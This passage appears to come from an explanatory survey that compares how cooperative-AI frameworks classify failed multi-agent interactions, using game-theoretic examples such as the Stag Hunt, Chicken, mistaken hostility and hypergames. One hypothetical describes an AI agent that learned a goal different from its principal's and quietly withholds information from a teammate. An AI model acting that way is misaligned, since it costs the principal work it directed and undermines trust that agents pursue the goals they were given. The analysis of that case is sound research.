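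General ability is not a good substitute for such a score. Across the eight models, the correlation between tasks completed and ratings on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, was only 0.16 and not statistically significant. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) similarly argues that models from different providers may be interchangeable in auctions but produce different results when negotiating or managing shared resources.

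Another approach breaks the ability to cooperate into parts. *Beyond the high score* (2025) analyses entries to a contest based on Melting Pot, a collection of simulated social situations for AI agents. It records what each situation requires, such as following a convention, reciprocating or forgiving, and uses an entry's scores to estimate how likely the entry is to have each of seven abilities. The method doesn't require calculating an equilibrium. However, an agent may fail to forgive because it does not want to, so these "abilities" can also include preferences.

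*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) analyzes when a principal should delegate to an agent while uncertain about the agent's preferences and beliefs. A principal must agree closely with the agent to prefer the agent's choice in every possible decision, but it can tolerate more misalignment if it delegates only a limited set of decisions. The analysis covers one principal and one agent, so it would need extending to apply to cooperation among several agents.

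## Seven failed interactions under each definition

Scores avoid the choice between labels, but most frameworks use labels. Applying their labels to the same seven cases shows where the frameworks differ. The first five cases use the payoffs of the five small games introduced at the start. In the first three, each player chose deliberately, expecting the other to match or give way. In the sixth, one principal gives two agents the same goal, but one learned a different goal in training and withholds help from its partner. In the seventh, two agents with compatible goals fight because each wrongly believes the other is hostile.

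In the table, S marks a verdict that the authors state, either for that game or for an example with the same structure. D marks a verdict that follows from their definition. "Undecided" means that the definition does not settle the case as described. The first two columns give the type of game, the third gives the type of failure, and the last gives the cause. Every case except the sixth is also a costly conflict in Clifton's sense, and the sixth may be one.

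| Failed interaction | Dafoe and colleagues | Stastny and colleagues | *Multi-Agent Risks* | Clifton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch in Pure Coordination | Common interest (D) | Pure coordination problem (S) | Miscoordination (S) | Miscoordination (D) |
| Different concerts in Bach or Stravinsky | Mixed motives (D) | Bargaining problem (S) | Conflict (D) | Miscoordination (D) |
| Crash in Chicken | Mixed motives (D) | Bargaining problem (D) | Conflict, arguably also miscoordination (D) | Miscoordination (S) |
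| Both hunt hares in the Stag Hunt | Mixed motives (D) | Not a coordination problem (D) | Conflict, arguably also miscoordination (D) | Inefficient equilibrium (S) |
| Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Mixed motives (D) | Social dilemma (S) | Conflict (D) | Inability to commit (S) |
| Teammate withholds help | Undecided | Not a bargaining problem (D) | Undecided | Undecided |
| Mistaken hostility | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Private information (D) |

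The definitions largely agree only on the mismatch in Pure Coordination. Most of their disagreements about the other interactions have one of three sources. In Bach or Stravinsky and Chicken, the players' interests clash, but wrong beliefs caused the loss. In the teammates case, the written goal differs from what one agent wants. In the mistaken hostility case, the agents perceive different games. The Stag Hunt fits none of these descriptions, since both hunters know the payoffs and predict each other correctly.

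### Clashing interests and wrong beliefs

In Bach or Stravinsky, it takes little overconfidence for the players to end up at different concerts. If the row player thinks the column player will choose Bach with probability *q*, going to Bach is worth 3*q* and going to Stravinsky 2(1 − *q*), so Bach is better when *q* is above 40%. The same threshold applies to the column player and Stravinsky. Two players who each see an even chance that the other will come to their preferred concert will therefore miss each other. In Chicken, where a crash is much worse, a driver has to be over 90% sure that the other will swerve before driving straight is the better choice.

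If either concert-goer had known what the other was about to do, they would have met, which supports Clifton's verdict of miscoordination. But their different tastes explain why they headed for different concerts, which supports the verdict of conflict. The two verdicts are compatible because the verdict of miscoordination concerns what the players expected, and the verdict of conflict concerns what they wanted.

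The choice of label matters more when someone proposes a remedy. If the column player announces "Stravinsky" first, the row player does best to follow. Each player therefore wants to announce first, and if both announce their favourites at once, they still face the original problem. Better information helps only if the players also have a way to decide whose announcement counts.

The bargaining label fits Chicken less neatly than it fits Bach or Stravinsky. Chicken has the conflicting equilibria of a bargaining problem, but players in such a problem should also miss an efficient outcome when they disagree about which equilibrium they are playing. In Chicken, only one of the two possible disagreements has that result. If each driver expects the other to swerve, both drive on and crash. If each expects the other to drive on, both swerve and get 0 each, which is efficient.

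The verdicts in the Prisoner's Dilemma row are easy to reconcile because a player's beliefs about the other player ordinarily don't affect their best choice. The players' interests differ, and they cannot commit to cooperating.

*Multi-Agent Risks* describes a complication for AI agents, which may often meet near-copies of themselves. Some decision theorists hold that a player should treat its own choice as evidence of what a similar player will choose. If a player thinks the other will make the same choice with probability *s*, its expected payoff by this reasoning is −*s* − 3(1 − *s*) from cooperating and −2*s* from defecting, so cooperating is better when *s* is above 75%. Two copies that reasoned this way would cooperate without any commitment. So if two copies defect, the explanation includes both their inability to commit and the way they reason about each other.

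### A teammate that learned another goal

Suppose a company tells two agents to finish as many tasks as they can between them, and one has information that the other needs. If it shares the information, each agent finishes five tasks. If it withholds the information, it still finishes five, but its partner finishes only one. Since the company's instruction is to maximize the combined total, sharing is worth 10 to each agent and withholding is worth 6. The agents have a common interest, so withholding is miscoordination under the survey's definition.

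The verdict changes with the goal that the withholding agent actually learned:

- If it cares only about its own tasks, it is indifferent, because it finishes five either way. Sharing would have helped its partner at nobody's expense, so the result is inefficient and counts as conflict in the survey's sense. It is not a costly conflict in Clifton's sense, because the withholding agent would gain nothing by sharing.
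- If it wants to finish more tasks than its partner, withholding gives it a lead of four instead of none. No alternative is better for both agents, so neither definition finds a failure.

The company loses four tasks in both cases, which is a loss "by our lights", to use the Center on Long-Term Risk's phrase. But one agent quietly outscoring another is hardly conflict in the ordinary sense. The second case seems better described as misalignment between an agent and its principal.

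Dafoe and colleagues draw the boundary in a similar place. They take the agents' preferences as given and treat aligning an agent's preferences with its principal's ("vertical" coordination) as largely a matter for other fields. Cooperative AI, in their view, mainly concerns "horizontal" coordination between several principals. Their classes therefore apply to the learned goal once it is known, but the case description doesn't specify that goal.

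Under Stastny and colleagues' definition, the case cannot be a bargaining problem, whatever the agent learned, because the teammates share one principal. This makes the label easy to apply, but two agents could haggle endlessly on behalf of the same company without it counting as a bargaining problem.

### The Stag Hunt

Hunting hares together is an inefficient outcome of a mixed-motive game, which is enough to make it conflict under the definitions in *Multi-Agent Risks*.

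"Conflict" is an odd word for two people who agree on the best outcome and never got in each other's way. Their failure might count as miscoordination, which the survey says can also occur in settings with "a substantial element of common interest". Agreement on the best outcome seems substantial, but the survey gives no threshold, so a reader could defend either label or both.

Classification under the strict definition depends partly on outcomes that did not happen. Suppose hares also take two people to catch, so that a hunter who goes after one alone gets 0 instead of 2. Both hunters now rank all the outcomes identically, with the stag first, then the hares, then any mismatch. Hunting hares together is still an equilibrium and still gives each hunter 1. The hunters behave as before and lose as much as before, but the strict definition now classifies the failure as miscoordination instead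 of conflict.

Under Stastny and colleagues' definition, neither version is a coordination problem, because sharing the stag is the only efficient equilibrium in both. They are interested in cases where agents have several good solutions and may pick different ones.

Clifton's view that this outcome is unlikely has some merit, since agents that predict each other well enough to reach an equilibrium would presumably notice that another equilibrium is better for both.

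Players who reason correctly can still reach the worse equilibrium out of caution. In the version of the Stag Hunt that Dafoe and colleagues use, sharing the stag is worth 1 to each hunter, waiting for it alone is worth −1.2, and hunting hares is worth 0 whatever the other does. A hunter who thinks the other is 50% likely to join in expects 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1.2 = −0.1 from the stag and does better hunting hares. The stag is worth trying only if the other is more than about 55% likely to join in. Two hunters who know nothing about each other will therefore both hunt hares, and afterwards each has some evidence that the other is a hare hunter.

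### Coordination failure in economics

Economists call such an outcome a coordination failure, and consider it important: everyone would gain if all changed their behaviour together, but nobody gains by changing alone. In *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, Cooper and John (1988) looked for what several theories of unemployment had in common. They used the term for a feature of each theory, that an economy could get stuck at a low level of activity although a better equilibrium existed.

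The two main properties in Cooper and John's model are positive spillovers, where each agent benefits when others do more, and strategic complementarity, where each agent has reason to do more when others do. Cooper and John prove that the game can have several symmetric equilibria only if it has strategic complementarity. If it also has positive spillovers throughout, everyone prefers the equilibria with more activity.

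One of their examples, taken from a 1983 paper by Bryant, is a production process in which the lowest effort determines the output everyone gets. Suppose each unit of output is worth 2 to an agent and each unit of effort costs 1. If everyone contributes 4 units, each agent gets 8 − 4 = 4. An agent that raises its effort to 5 gets 8 − 5 = 3, because output does not rise, and one that lowers it to 3 gets 6 − 3 = 3. No agent gains by changing its effort alone, although each would get 10 if all contributed 10. If two agents can choose only effort levels 1 and 3, the game is a Stag Hunt. Both get 3 if they choose the high level and 1 if they choose the low level. If they choose different levels, the one that works harder gets −1 and the other gets 1.

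Macroeconomists still use the term. In *Coordinating business cycles*, Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2025) build a theory of business cycles around coordination failures, in which firms want to produce more when other firms do.

Coordination failure in this sense never overlaps with miscoordination in Clifton's sense, because coordination failure requires the agents to be in equilibrium and miscoordination requires them not to be. A mismatch in Pure Coordination is therefore miscoordination but not a coordination failure. When two hunters settle for hares, that is a coordination failure but not miscoordination.

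Under Cooper and John's definition, mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is not a coordination failure either, because the game has no better equilibrium. But it does fit the part of their description that says nobody gains by changing alone. Without the requirement of a better equilibrium, their definition would be close to the everyday usage, which covers both games.

### Mistaken hostility

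Economists who study war give the same equilibrium a different name. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) uses the Stag Hunt to model how wars start, and calls the game's good equilibrium "peace" and its bad one "conflict".

The idea behind the model goes back at least to the 1970s, when the political scientist Robert Jervis described spirals in which each side escalates in response to the other. The usual example is the period before the First World War. Edward Grey, then Britain's foreign secretary, later argued that each side had taken the other's arms purchases as hostile acts, and that this led to an arms race and a web of alliances. Jervis attributed much of this to psychology and errors of judgement. Andrew Kydd later showed with a formal model that rational states could escalate in the same way.

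In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's version, two players each choose a dovish or a hawkish action. A normal player gets 1 if both are dovish and 0 if both are hawkish. It gets *g*, which is less than 1, if it is hawkish and the other is dovish, and −*l* if it is dovish and the other is hawkish. A "bad" player is always hawkish. Each player knows its own type but thinks the other is bad with probability *μ*.

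Even if all normal players were dovish, a normal player would expect (1 − *μ*) − *μl* from the dovish action and (1 − *μ*)*g* from the hawkish one. Fighting is therefore the better choice when

*μ* > (1 − *g*) / (1 − *g* + *l*).

Suppose *g* is 0.5 and *l* is 4.5, so that trusting the wrong player leads to a large loss. The threshold is then 10%. If 15% of players are bad, all the normal ones fight as well, and 0.85 × 0.85 = 72% of the fights are between two players who both wanted peace. If only one side's suspicion is above the threshold, that side will be hawkish, and the other side will expect this and be hawkish too.

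Researchers disagree about how common such tragic fights are. Kydd concluded from a one-shot model that they are probably a small share of all conflicts, especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that this conclusion need not hold when the players meet repeatedly. If neither side can tell when the other has misread its actions, a single misreading can start a long or even permanent spiral of conflict.

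The survey's label for a fight between two normal players depends on payoffs that the phrase "compatible goals" does not specify. If a one-sided attack hurts the attacker exactly as much as the victim (*g* = −*l*), both players rank all the outcomes identically, and the fight is miscoordination. If the attacker does better than the victim, the game has mixed motives and the fight is conflict. Dafoe and colleagues' classes separate the two cases in the same way.

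Private information best matches the cause under Clifton's list, rather than miscoordination, because neither player knows how willing the other is to fight. The players' beliefs in the example are correct on average, since 15% of players really are bad, but wrong about the particular opponent they face.

Fearon's view that two states could resolve a Stag Hunt by talking is plausible if each knows that the other prefers peace. Here, a bad player would also claim to be peaceful, in the hope of facing a dove, so the claim doesn't show that a player is peaceful.

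Actions can prove more. If one player moves first and the other sees the move clearly, a dovish move shows that the first player is normal, and a normal second player will then be dovish too. The first player therefore gains by being dovish as long as *μ* is below 1/(1 + *l*), which is about 18% with these payoffs. If *μ* were 15%, two normal players would fight if they moved at the same time but not if they moved in turn. AI systems might also have better ways to prove their intentions. Clifton suggests they could let others inspect copies of them.

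### When each side perceives a different game

Mistaken hostility can be described with a single payoff table and some added uncertainty, or with a hypergame, in which each agent has its own version of the game. Peter Bennett introduced the idea of a hypergame in 1977. Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025), in *Hypergames*, define an agent's perceived game as the players it thinks are involved and the actions and preferences it thinks each of them has. The perceived games can differ in any of these respects.

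In *The arms race as a hypergame*, Bennett and Dando (1982) applied the idea to the arms race of their day. They considered the possibility that each side was acting mainly out of genuine fear of the other, and asked why such a cycle of distrust is so hard to break.

In this example, sides A and B both have Stag Hunt preferences. Each likes mutual disarmament best, followed by arming alone, both arming, and disarming alone. But each thinks the other has Prisoner's Dilemma preferences and would most like to arm alone. The causes in the last column follow from Clifton's definitions.

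| Version of the game | A's preferences | B's preferences | Equilibria | Cause if both arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As A sees it | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma | Both arm | Inability to commit |
| As B sees it | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt | Both arm | Inability to commit |
| As it is | Stag Hunt | Stag Hunt | Both disarm, or both arm | Private information |

Both sides arming is an equilibrium in A's version of the game and in B's, so it is what Trencsenyi and colleagues call a hypergame Nash equilibrium. Each side correctly predicts what the other will do and is wrong only about why. Nothing that happens contradicts either side's view, so the mistake can last indefinitely. *hypergames 101*, a post on the Alignment Forum, calls such equilibria "hypergame-preserving", as opposed to those that give some player unexpected information.

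The two sides would also misdiagnose their problem. Each would say the other cannot be trusted to keep an agreement, and would ask for a treaty with strict enforcement. Such a treaty would work, but proof of each other's intentions would be enough. This fits Bennett and Dando's view that many bad decisions come from "asking the wrong question" rather than from poor analysis.

Correcting one side's mistake does not end the arms race. Suppose A learns that B is peaceful but still thinks A is hostile. A will expect B to arm, and A's best response is to arm too. A will therefore keep arming unless it can change B's mind.

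Perceived games can also differ in which actions are available. Trencsenyi and colleagues illustrate this with a game of rock-paper-scissors in which one player does not know that scissors exist, and compare it to Bennett and Dando's earlier analysis of the fall of France in 1940. Similarly, if one scheduling agent can settle the choice of restaurant by tossing a coin but the other does not know this is possible, they are playing different games. An observer then has to decide whose list of options to use before calling the missed lunch inefficient.

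Stastny and colleagues assume that every agent knows the others' rewards, so their definitions do not settle how to classify mistaken hostility. They acknowledge that this assumption may be unrealistic and mention disagreements over beliefs as a subject for future work.

### Information that would settle each case

Some of the disagreements would remain no matter how much evidence was available. Even if an observer knew everything about the two concert-goers, their failure would still be conflict under the survey's definitions, while its cause would be miscoordination under Clifton's. More information can, however, settle the verdict within each framework. The table lists the most useful question for each case and the verdicts that follow from the answers.

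| Failed interaction | What an observer needs to know | How the answer changes the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch in Pure Coordination | Whether the players expected to match or chose at random | If both tossed coins, Clifton's cause is an inefficient equilibrium |
| Different concerts | What each player expected the other to do, and why | If each was testing how much the other cared, the cause is private information |
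| Crash in Chicken | How small a difference in objectives counts as approximately none | A generous threshold adds miscoordination to the survey's verdict of conflict |
| Both hunt hares | What each hunter gets when only one hunts a hare | If both get the same, the survey's verdict is miscoordination |
| Mutual defection | Whether the payoffs match what the players want | If each values the other's payoff as much as their own, it is miscoordination |
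| Teammate withholds help | What the agent learned to want, and what helping costs it | The survey's verdict can be miscoordination, conflict or no failure |
| Mistaken hostility | How each agent ranks a one-sided attack, and whether it could have proved its intentions | Identical rankings make it miscoordination for the survey; if proof was available, private information alone does not explain the fight |

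The questions about payoffs are easiest to answer when someone designed the game and hardest when the agents' goals come from training. Answering the questions about expectations requires evidence from before the result was known, because an agent asked afterwards may give whatever explanation fits the result.

Mistaken hostility is unusual because a single experiment can test for it. According to *hypergames 101*, a hypergame becomes an ordinary game once every player has complete information. An experimenter could therefore show two fighting agents verified records of each other's goals and change nothing else. If the fighting stops, hidden goals were keeping it going. If it continues, the agents may really be hostile, or they may be stuck in the bad equilibrium of a Stag Hunt, each still expecting the other to attack. A second trial, in which one agent has to move first while the other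 watches, would separate these two explanations.
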